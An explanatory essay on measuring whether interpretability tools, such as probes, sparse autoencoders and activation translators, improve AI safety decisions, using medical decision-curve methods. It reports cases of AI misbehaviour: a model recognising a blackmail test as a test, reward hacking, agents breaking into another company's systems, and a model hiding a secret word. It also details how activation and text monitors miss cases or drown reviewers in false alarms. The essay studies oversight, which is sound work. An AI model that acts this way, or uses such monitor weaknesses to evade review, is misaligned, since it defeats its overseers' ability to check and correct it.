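# Measuring whether interpretability outputs improve AI safety decisions

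## Which safety decisions could interpretability inform, and what does it supply?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to what the model writes or does. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into long lists of numbers called activations and uses them to compute the next word. Interpretability tools turn these numbers into outputs people can use, such as scores, labels or written explanations. Developers of the most capable models now run such tools on their own systems before and after release. Most research on the tools examines whether their outputs are accurate. It is harder to measure whether the outputs help people make better safety decisions.

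Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs a safety test that measures whether its models will resort to blackmail. In a simulated setting, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, with written reasoning that never mentioned a test. When the researchers used a tool to translate the model's activations into English, the translation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

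Anthropic used the same tool to audit Opus 4.6 before release. Suppose a developer gets a reading like this one a week before launch, on a test the model passed. If the model recognised the test, it may have behaved well for that reason, so the pass is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The developer could release anyway, rewrite the scenario to look more real and run it again, search the training data for whatever taught the model to be suspicious, or launch on schedule and watch live use more closely. The reading might also be wrong. The tool makes false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, and nobody can observe what the model actually believed.

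### Four decisions and the price of getting them wrong

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count something as an action only if people decide on it in response to an interpretability finding and it "would not have been taken otherwise". This demanding standard only makes sense when applied to a specific decision. Four kinds of decision matter here.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's risk policy, make the final decision to release, delay or restrict a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, when the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks from other developers' systems. Such decisions are rare. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with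 a separate analysis whenever it launches a significantly more capable model. Releasing a dangerous model can irreversibly harm people outside the company, while holding back a safe one costs revenue and deprives users of a useful product.

Restricting access to a model is an intermediate option. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, then restored limited access once it had built new tests and monitoring (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The evidence in that case was behavioural, but behavioural evidence is not always conclusive. Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its risk thresholds for Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

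**Where to aim red-teaming.** Red-teamers attack their own company's model to find failures before anyone else does. The people running the audit decide where to look next, perhaps several times a day. A false lead wastes an afternoon, while a missed lead can leave a serious failure undiscovered at launch, although another tester may find it. Weak evidence is often good enough for this decision because the tester checks it straight away.

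**What to change in training.** The teams that build the training data and set the rewards decide what to change whenever a training checkpoint misbehaves. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. The idea that the user's first language was not English kept recurring in the translated activations, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, a particular fault in the data: someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A wrong diagnosis would have wasted a round of retraining, left the fault in place and perhaps introduced another. Stopping training altogether is more disruptive. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and it held back certain larger runs for longer.

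**Which live transcripts to review.** A safety team sets a rule once, and software applies it to every session. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose bottom layer is activation probes (small classifiers run on a model's activations). The layers above are a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Each false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time or a few cents of computing, but a busy deployment can generate thousands. The harm from a miss depends on what the agent goes on to do.

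The same interpretability result can therefore be enough evidence for one of these decisions and too little for another. If a handful of activations indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, that easily justifies an afternoon of red-teaming but is weak grounds for cancelling a launch. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) go further and object to making internal evidence the gate for deployment at all. They would use it alongside behavioural tests, independent review and the views of affected people, because knowing how a system works does not establish that anyone will monitor it or withdraw it when it fails.

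### What the tools produce

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to tell examples with some property, such as deception, from examples without it. It gives new text a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which to act. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for reward hacking, where a model earns a good grade by cheating on its task. Probes need little enough compute to run continuously, but each one covers only the property its builders thought of.

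Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require such a guess in advance. An SAE is a network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. People or other models label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. The output is a list of labelled features and their strengths. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the calculator had returned anything. The model had already computed the answer and relied on that result. However, SAE features can leave gaps and are sometimes difficult to label.

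An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which it takes as part of its input. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researcher records activations from the model under study and writes a question containing placeholder symbols. Software then adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders, and the oracle replies in ordinary language. Asking questions this way is convenient but risky, because a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points, and some answers were made up but stated confidently.

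Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tool used in the blackmail case, do not need the question. One model turns an activation into a short text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation, so the text has to carry information about it. The text can still contain falsehoods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA output for themes and trust a specific claim more when it recurs across neighbouring words. NLAs also require considerable computation, writing about 500 tokens (word fragments) for each activation. This makes it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than roughly ten thousand tokens. That limit is acceptable for an auditor but not for a system that screens all live traffic, which is one reason to put probes at the bottom layer.

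Steering is an intervention in which a researcher changes a model's activations and observes what it does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse" and converted the edit into a change in activations. When they applied this change midway through a rhyming couplet, Opus 4.6 switched its rhyme about half the time, which is evidence that the explanation reflected something the model was using. In the blackmail case, a developer could steer the model away from recognising that it is being tested and see whether it still behaves well.

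### Counting errors, and compared with what

Four terms recur in any assessment of a detector, and they are easiest to define with a table of counts. In the invented example below, a probe screens 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real problem.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases with a problem, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the probe flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Even at these rates, only 16 of the 65 flags, about a quarter, point to a real problem, because prevalence is so low. If only 1 in 1,000 transcripts had a problem, and the probe's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same, fewer than 2% of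 flags would point to a real problem.

The comparator, which is not in the table, is whatever the decision-maker would have used without the interpretability output. Suppose a language model that only reads the transcripts already catches 14 of the 20 problems, including 13 of the 16 that the probe catches. Although the probe's sensitivity is 80%, it then adds only three catches, and the team has to read up to 49 more harmless transcripts to get them.

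The existing methods that interpretability would be compared against are often strong. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a text-based monitor that reads agents' actions and written reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits as ways to assess whole models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, where it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

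The choice of comparator can change how impressive a result looks. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method, meaning one that looks inside the model. The best black-box method, which used only inputs and outputs, simply wrote the opening of a sentence, such as "The secret is", in the user's voice and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

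The blackmail case also has an easy method to compare against, which is to ask the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this might work, but object that the model may notice clues on rereading the whole transcript that it missed the first time, and that a deceptive model may lie. Both objections are reasonable, but they are also reasons to run the two methods side by side. Cases where the answers differ would be the interesting ones.

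### Six levels between a good signal and a good result

Medicine faced this problem decades earlier with scanners. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), Fryback and Thornbury arranged the possible benefits of a scan in six levels. They argued that success at each level is necessary, but never sufficient, for success at the levels above it. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* has since adapted the scheme to AI software that reads scans, and *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing* has adapted it to DNA sequencing. The scheme also fits interpretability fairly well.

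| Level | In medicine | For an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality of the image | Stable output that reflects the activations |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity and false-positive rate on cases with known answers |
| 3 | Effect on the clinician's thinking | A change in the developer's estimate of the risk |
| 4 | Effect on treatment | A different choice about release, red-teaming, training or review |
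| 5 | Patient outcome | Fewer harmful failures, or fewer needless delays |
| 6 | Value to society | Benefits that exceed the full cost, including to people outside the company |

A medical scan may succeed at levels 1 and 2 and still do less good than a scan of lower quality. According to *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, an excellent MRI scan, read by an expert, for a healthy 42-year-old with two weeks of ordinary back pain may do less good than an average head scan of a young painter who has fallen off a ladder.

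Interpretability tools can stall at any of these steps. As training goes on, NLAs get better at reconstructing activations, which is progress at level 1, but the rate of false claims in their explanations stays roughly flat. An accurate probe may flag only cases that the text monitor had already caught, and so change nobody's estimate of the risk. To find out whether the estimate changed, someone has to record what the decision-maker believed before and after seeing the probe's results. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly calls for decision-makers to make their understanding explicit enough for an auditor to assess.

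Developers can also accept an interpretability result without acting differently. A release committee might be convinced that the model detected that the blackmail scenario was a test, but have no better test to run and no further safeguard to add.

Acting on an accurate signal does not guarantee a better outcome either. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu et al., 2026) studied language models that triage medical cases. The models' internal representations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but their answers lagged by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers tried four ways of correcting the answers by intervening inside the models. Only one fixed more errors than it caused, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards. Another spoiled correct detections at a higher rate than it fixed misses, at every strength tested. To judge such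 a trade-off, a decision-maker has to weigh the two kinds of error on one scale, as the measure called net benefit does.

Level 6 takes cost into account. The main stage of training an NLA for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and frontier models are far larger. The same money could buy more behavioural testing.

Researchers don't have to work through these levels in order, and a trial that measured outcomes directly would be welcome. But most work stays at the lower levels. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* finds that radiology research rarely goes beyond technical quality and accuracy. Laboratory tests show a similar pattern, partly because of regulation. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that manufacturers' submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration concentrate on the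 two lowest levels, though insurers deciding what to pay for may want more. Interpretability has no equivalent of these insurers. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, writes that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". Orgad and colleagues report that even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, more than a fifth of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

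## How does net benefit compare ways of acting on a warning?

A safety team that reviews an AI agent's transcripts can mistakenly spend time on a harmless transcript or leave a bad one unread. Accuracy statistics such as sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how often a tool leads to each mistake, but not how much each mistake matters. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a medical example. One cancer test leads to biopsies for 25 patients with cancer and 75 without it. A new test would avoid 25 of the unnecessary biopsies but miss three of the cancers. Whether the new test is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

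### The probability at which acting pays

Doctors routinely make such judgements by intuition. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill and needs quick treatment. But they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy to someone with a suspicious spot on the lung. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits the physicians Pauker and Kassirer with bringing the idea of a threshold into clinical decision-making in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*.

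It carries over directly to transcripts. Suppose a transcript contains a real problem with probability p, and a reviewer has to choose whether to read it. Each of the four possible outcomes has some value to the team:

| | Real problem | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | U1 | U2 |
| Leave it | U3 | U4 |

Reading has an expected value of p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2. Leaving the transcript has an expected value of p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. If the transcript is bad, reading it gains B = U1 − U3. If it is harmless, reading it loses H = U4 − U2. The two choices are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the action threshold:

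t = H / (B + H)

Reading is the better choice above this probability, which depends only on the ratio of H to B. A threshold of 10% means that missing a real problem is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reading a transcript costs $20 of staff time and catching a bad one prevents $1,000 of damage. Then H is $20, B is $980, and the threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. If the damage were only $200, the threshold would be 10%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio of a precaution's cost to the loss it prevents in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They credit the underlying cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

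The benefit also depends on how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. A drug that cut the risk by a fifth would be worth taking at a 5% risk. Likewise, if reading a bad transcript prevents the damage only half the time, the expected saving falls to $500 and the team's threshold doubles to 4%.

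Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that it is easy to count the same uncertainty twice. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. If doctors define the disease as the second clot, p already includes the chance of that clot, so the benefit must not include it too. A safety team must define a "bad" transcript with the same care. If "bad" means that an agent tried to delete files without permission, the chance that the deletion would have done damage belongs in B, but if it means that damage would have followed, p already includes that chance.

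### Putting catches and false alarms on one scale

The threshold settles what to do about a single transcript. To compare tools, a team has to add up the results over many. Suppose that a tool flags some of n transcripts and the team reads all the flagged ones. Of these, TP are true positives (real problems) and FP are false positives. Compared with reading nothing, the team gains TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by n × B, and using the fact that H/B equals t/(1 − t), gives the net benefit:

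net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.007 is equivalent to catching seven problems in every 1,000 transcripts with no false alarms.

A useful tool must have a higher net benefit than both acting on none of the cases and acting on all of them, neither of which requires a tool. Acting on none has a net benefit of zero because it produces no true or false positives. Acting on all of them catches every problem but also raises a false alarm for every harmless case.

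Acting on every case can have a higher net benefit than acting only on those a warning flags. In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with raised levels of a protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. A new blood marker flags 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of 0.167, compared with 0.164 for doing one only on men with a positive marker. Although the marker finds 88% of the aggressive tumours, relying on it would leave these patients slightly worse off. The marker is the better choice only at thresholds above about 11%.

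### Ten thousand transcripts

No published study appears to report the net benefit of an interpretability tool, so the numbers in this example are invented. An AI company has 10,000 agent transcripts, of which 100 are bad. A text monitor, which reads what the agent wrote and did, has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 60 bad transcripts and 99 harmless ones. A probe on the agent's activations has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it flags 90 bad transcripts and 990 harmless ones.

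At a threshold of 2%, the net benefit is about 0.0058 for the monitor and 0.0070 for the probe. At 10%, it is 0.0049 for the monitor and −0.0020 for the probe, so reading the probe's flags would be worse than reading nothing. The table gives these results as net catches per 10,000 transcripts.

| Action threshold | False alarms worth accepting per catch | Read all | Probe | Monitor | Read none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
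| 0.1% | 999 | 90 | 89 | 60 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 80 | 59 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | −102 | 70 | 58 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | −421 | 38 | 55 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −1,000 | −20 | 49 | 0 |

Switching from the monitor to the probe produces 30 more catches and 891 more false alarms, or about 30 false alarms for each extra catch. The switch is worthwhile only for a team whose threshold is below about 3.3%. At the earlier figures of $20 per reading and $1,000 of damage, the probe saves the company $68,400 and the monitor saves $56,820. If the damage is only $200, the monitor saves $8,820 and the probe loses $3,600.

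The usual accuracy measures would not show this reversal. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad transcripts flagged and the share of harmless ones left alone. It is 90% for the probe and 79.5% for the monitor, however bad each kind of error is. Plain accuracy is the share of all transcripts classified correctly. It is 90% for the probe, 98.6% for the monitor, and highest, at 99%, for reading nothing. Flores and colleagues show that plain accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

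A real comparison would have to drop some of the example's simplifications. The example fixes each tool's alarm setting, but a probe produces a score, and a team with a threshold of 10% could require a higher score before reading a transcript. The negative result at 10% therefore applies only to this setting of the probe, and a stricter one might help. Net benefit also treats all bad transcripts as equally bad, so a tool that finds mostly minor problems can look better than it is. A real team would also include the strategy of using both tools together.

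The calculation also assumes that the team can read everything a tool flags. The probe produces 1,080 flags and the monitor 159. A team with time for only 159 transcripts would find 60 bad ones among the monitor's flags, and about 13 in a random selection from the probe's. It would presumably find more than 13 if it read the probe's highest-scoring transcripts first. When a team can read only a fixed number of transcripts, Flores and colleagues recommend measures of how well a tool ranks cases, such as the share of real problems among the top 159.

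Net benefit can also account for the burden of running the tool. Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests a doctor would be willing to do to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. A doctor who would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one aggressive cancer should subtract 1/30, or 0.033. A probe takes so little compute that the subtraction would hardly matter. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of words about every activation, so it might be worth running on no more than 500 transcripts per catch. If it had the same error rates as the probe, subtracting 1/500 would lower its net benefit at a threshold of 2% from 0.0070 to 0.0050, below the monitor's.

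### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve, introduced by Vickers and Elkin in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), graphs figures like those in the table. It plots net benefit (vertical axis) against the action threshold (horizontal axis), with one line for each strategy, including acting on all and acting on none. Low thresholds, on the left, suit people who mainly fear missing a problem, and high thresholds, on the right, suit people who mainly fear wasted effort. The best strategy at any threshold is the one with the highest line. The calculation is simple, and *Decision Curve Analysis*, a website from MSKCC, the cancer centre where Vickers works, offers code for it in four programming languages.

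The team has to decide which range of thresholds matters before it looks at the lines on the graph. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist explaining a range for prostate biopsies. The urologist's own threshold is a risk of about 10%, and some colleagues would go as low as 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because the biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of cases. Some older patients might want a risk of 15% before agreeing, but few would refuse a biopsy at 20%. The urologist therefore arrives at a range of 5% to 20% by ruling out unreasonable thresholds, without having to find the correct one.

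A head of transcript review could reason the same way. Nobody would read 100 transcripts to find one problem, since reading at random would do as well. The most cautious reviewer might read 50, which corresponds to a threshold of 2%. Everyone would be willing to read ten, which corresponds to 10%. Between these thresholds, the probe is better at the lower end and the monitor is better over most of the range. When no strategy is best across the whole range, Vickers and colleagues, in the 2019 guide, would typically call the new tool unproven, or useful only to people with particular preferences, which would be a fair verdict on the probe.

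*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, argues that testing makes sense only over a middle range of disease probabilities. Below that range the doctor should do nothing, and above it the doctor should treat without testing. The decision curve has a similar middle range. The probe beats both reading everything and reading nothing at thresholds from about 0.1% to 8.3%. Outside that range, a team choosing among these three options would do at least as well without the probe.

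### Scores that mislead, and other errors

When a tool gives a probability instead of a flag, the team compares it with their threshold. This works only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the transcripts with a score of 5% turn out to be bad. Vickers and colleagues (2019) imagine dividing a cancer model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so measures of ranking would not change. But a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4%, and would probably decline the biopsy.

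Probes are prone to the opposite error. Researchers often train them on equal numbers of good and bad examples. In such a set, 90% of the invented probe's flags would be correct, compared with only 8.3% among the company's transcripts. A team with a 10% threshold that believed the 90% figure would read every flag and do worse than if it had ignored the probe. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that any gap between the predicted and true probability lowers net benefit, so a decision curve drawn from representative data will reveal the problem. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line that shows the best net benefit the model could reach with corrected scores. In their simulated example, correction alone would greatly improve the model at thresholds between 10% and 60%.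 If the gap between the two lines is large, a team should correct the scores before deciding whether to discard the tool.

Vickers lists other mistakes in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023). The most basic is to draw the curve without saying what decision it concerns. A study of a deception probe would make this mistake if it didn't specify whether a flag leads to a human review or to shutting the agent down. The difference matters because a false alarm does far more harm if it shuts the agent down.

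Some researchers mistakenly choose the threshold where their model looks best. In one of Vickers's examples, a cancer model has the highest net benefit at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Typical thresholds for a biopsy are around 10%, where the model would do harm, so it would be wrong to conclude that doctors should use the model with the higher thresholds. Plotting too wide a range of thresholds encourages this mistake, and so does claiming a benefit "over a wide range" regardless of the result.

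Testing a model on the data that trained it, without a correction, makes it look better than it is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a model built from 20 random numbers for each of 500 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. Tested on the same patients, it typically ranks a sick patient above a healthy one about 70% of the time, although its true rate is 50%. The danger is greater for a probe, which may have thousands of activations to draw on. Of the three corrections the paper compares in simulations, the least biased at the lower thresholds tested was usually to split the data into ten parts, score each part with a model trained on the other nine, and repeat with new splits.

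The remaining errors are leaving a large empty area below zero on the graph and plotting random jumps that come from having few cases. Vickers would smooth out the jumps, though some statisticians prefer to show the data as they are.

### Should the difference be statistically significant?

The sample has only 100 bad transcripts, so some of the difference between the tools could be due to luck. At a threshold of 2%, the probe leads by about 12 net catches per 10,000 transcripts. If the two tools make their errors independently, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about −1 to 25. Because the interval includes zero, the difference would not be significant by a conventional test, and a team that required significance would stay with the monitor.

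Vickers and colleagues argue in the 2019 guide for choosing the option with the better estimated result, even if the difference is not statistically significant. They give the example of someone rushing home who can take either of two buses. Past journeys averaged 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other, and the difference is not significant. The traveller has to take one of the buses and should take the one that is probably faster. The company likewise has to use some method of review tomorrow. If it required significance before switching, it would keep its current method and, on the best estimate, forgo 12 net catches in every 10,000 transcripts.

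This argument is sound if the estimate is unbiased and the comparison includes all the costs, but neither is certain in practice. If a team tries 20 probes and picks the one with the highest net benefit, part of that probe's lead will be luck, and the lead will probably be smaller in a fresh sample. Changing monitors also takes engineering time, which the comparison may leave out. Vickers and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that doctors might reasonably want more assurance before abandoning a well-accepted practice, and that a confidence interval can help show whether more research is worthwhile.

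### One number for a range of thresholds

The invented team still has to choose between a probe that is better at a 2% threshold and a monitor that is better at 10%. A single score such as the Brier score is poorly suited to this choice because most of its weight falls on trade-offs that nobody on the team would accept. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a problem and 0 for none. It equals the average loss from using the predictions at every threshold from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, so only 8% of the weight falls on thresholds between 2% and 10%. Assel and colleagues raised essentially this objection in 2017.

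Millard and colleagues worked out how the Brier score relates to decision curves. A Brier curve plots the loss at each threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. At any threshold t, the two curves have a fixed relationship:

net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − t))

At a single threshold, therefore, the model with the higher net benefit always has the lower Brier loss. Both methods pick the same winner.

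Net benefit is harder to compare between thresholds because it counts every catch as worth 1, even though a catch may be worth much more to one team than to another. The monitor's result falls only from 58 net catches at a 2% threshold to 49 at 10%, but in the dollar example those results are worth $56,820 and $8,820. Brier curves instead assume that the costs of the two errors always add up to the same total. Millard and colleagues examine several medical cases and find that either assumption can fail.

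Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss only over the thresholds that people consider plausible. They tested this on the decision to prescribe tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. Different recommendations have set the threshold at a cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers adjusted one prediction model to perform well around 2%. It had the worst Brier score of the four models they compared, but the lowest average loss between 1.66% and 3%.

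When the transcript team applies the same method with equal weight on every threshold from 2% to 10%, the average loss per 10,000 transcripts is equivalent to 44 missed problems for the monitor and 69 for the probe. The monitor does better under this weighting, but equal weighting is itself a choice, and a team that put most of the weight below 3% would prefer the probe.

### When people cannot agree on a price

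For many everyday decisions, a team can use a decision curve without putting a dollar value on harms such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It only has to say roughly how many harmless transcripts it would read to catch one such case. For those decisions, this answers the objection that calculations like these are out of place because the harms AI might cause have no price. Vickers and colleagues (2016) add that a risk score is useless to doctors who have no idea what risk would justify acting. A company that reads some transcripts and leaves others has already accepted a trade-off, even if no one has written it down.

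Treating a harm as infinitely bad amounts to choosing a threshold of zero, which means acting on every case. In the example, reading all 10,000 transcripts instead of using the probe would catch ten more problems and cost an extra $178,400. If each problem would do more than about $18,000 of damage and the company has the staff, it should read them all.

The objection is much stronger where people cannot agree even on a range. Specialists have studied breast cancer for decades, and the thresholds they recommend for tamoxifen still differ by almost a factor of two. For a catastrophe caused by an AI model, reasonable people might differ by a factor of thousands. The developer bears most of the losses from a delayed release, while people outside the company would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous one, so the two groups have reason to set different thresholds. A decision curve can show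 which option suits each group, but it cannot determine whose threshold should count.

Release decisions also lack the data that a decision curve requires. A company can collect 10,000 transcripts and find out which were bad, but it releases only a few major models a year and may never learn whether a model it held back was dangerous. A board could still use the action threshold by writing down, before it sees the results of an audit, how probable a serious flaw would have to be for it to delay the launch.

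## Why can an accurate detector fail to improve decisions?

The hypothetical probe caught 50% more problems than the text monitor, yet it was the worse choice across most of the threshold range. Lower error rates might not have made it the better choice. Even when people read its output correctly, a very accurate detector can fail to improve decisions because the problem is rare, a cheaper test catches the same cases, the detector costs too much to run, or real use differs from the test data.

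### Rare problems

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one agent transcript in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million transcripts, the detector catches 95 of the 100 bad ones, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged transcripts for each bad one found.

A team with an action threshold of 2% accepts up to 49 false alarms per catch. At that rate, the detector's 10,000 false alarms cancel out 204 catches, but it made only 95. Its net benefit is −109 catches per million transcripts, so the team would do better to review nothing. The same detector would be excellent if bad transcripts were common.

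| Prevalence | Catches per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are real | Net catches at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 9,298 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 746 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | −109 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | −195 |

The detector breaks even at a prevalence of roughly 1 in 4,700, where 2% of its flags are real, matching the team's threshold. For any detector, reading the flags is better than reading nothing only if the share of flags that are real is above the threshold.

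The team could require a higher score before flagging a transcript. A false-positive rate below 0.47% would be enough if sensitivity stayed at 95%, but the detector also misses more problems at a higher threshold.

A better remedy is to put a filter that is inexpensive to run before the detector. Suppose the filter passes on 2% of transcripts, including 90 of the 100 bad ones. The detector then sees 20,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 222 is bad. If its error rates hold, it catches about 86 bad transcripts and raises only 199 false alarms, for a net benefit of 81 catches. Either tool alone would have a negative net benefit. The filter's would be −316, because it passes on almost 20,000 harmless transcripts.

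The harmless transcripts that get through the filter look suspicious, so the detector may flag them more often than it flags other harmless transcripts. Using both tools is still worthwhile if the detector flags fewer than about 21% of the ones that get through. If both tools wrongly flag the same 10,000 harmless transcripts, the filter removes no false alarms.

Anthropic uses this two-stage design to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then uses a combination of the two scores to determine whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At these rates, about 55,000 of every million queries would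 go to the second stage and 500 would be refused, though the number of harmful requests may differ from the number of refusals.

Researchers usually summarise a probe with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is the same whether bad cases are common or rare, so it cannot reveal the rarity problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared AUROC with how detectors perform when an operator has to set an alarm. Two monitors that used activations had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93. With alarms set to keep false positives under 5%, they caught 64% and 72%, respectively, of the cases they should have caught.

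Another of Gao's tests involved predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at a 5% false-positive rate. The test is small, and the AUROC ranks single attempts, while each case groups up to ten. Still, an operator who had seen only the AUROC would have expected much better detection. The 5% false-positive rate is also five times the rate that made the invented detector fail.

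False alarms also accumulate when software checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate, ten independent checks raise at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks, and twenty do so on 64%. If the checks always agree, the rate per task stays at 5%. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it applies to a step, a transcript or a whole task.

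Very low false-positive rates are hard to verify. Under Gao's method, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set the alarm threshold. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 such cases, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao measured catches and false alarms but not the burden of reviewing or blocking cases, so the study does not measure whether the alarms improve decisions.

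### A cheaper test that catches the same cases

Doctors face a similar question when deciding whether to add a blood test to what they already know about a patient. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) gives the example of patients with chest pain, some of whom need cardiac catheterization, an invasive heart procedure. One model predicts the risk of coronary artery disease from age and sex, and another adds cholesterol. The benefit of adding cholesterol is the second model's net benefit minus the first's, at the same threshold.

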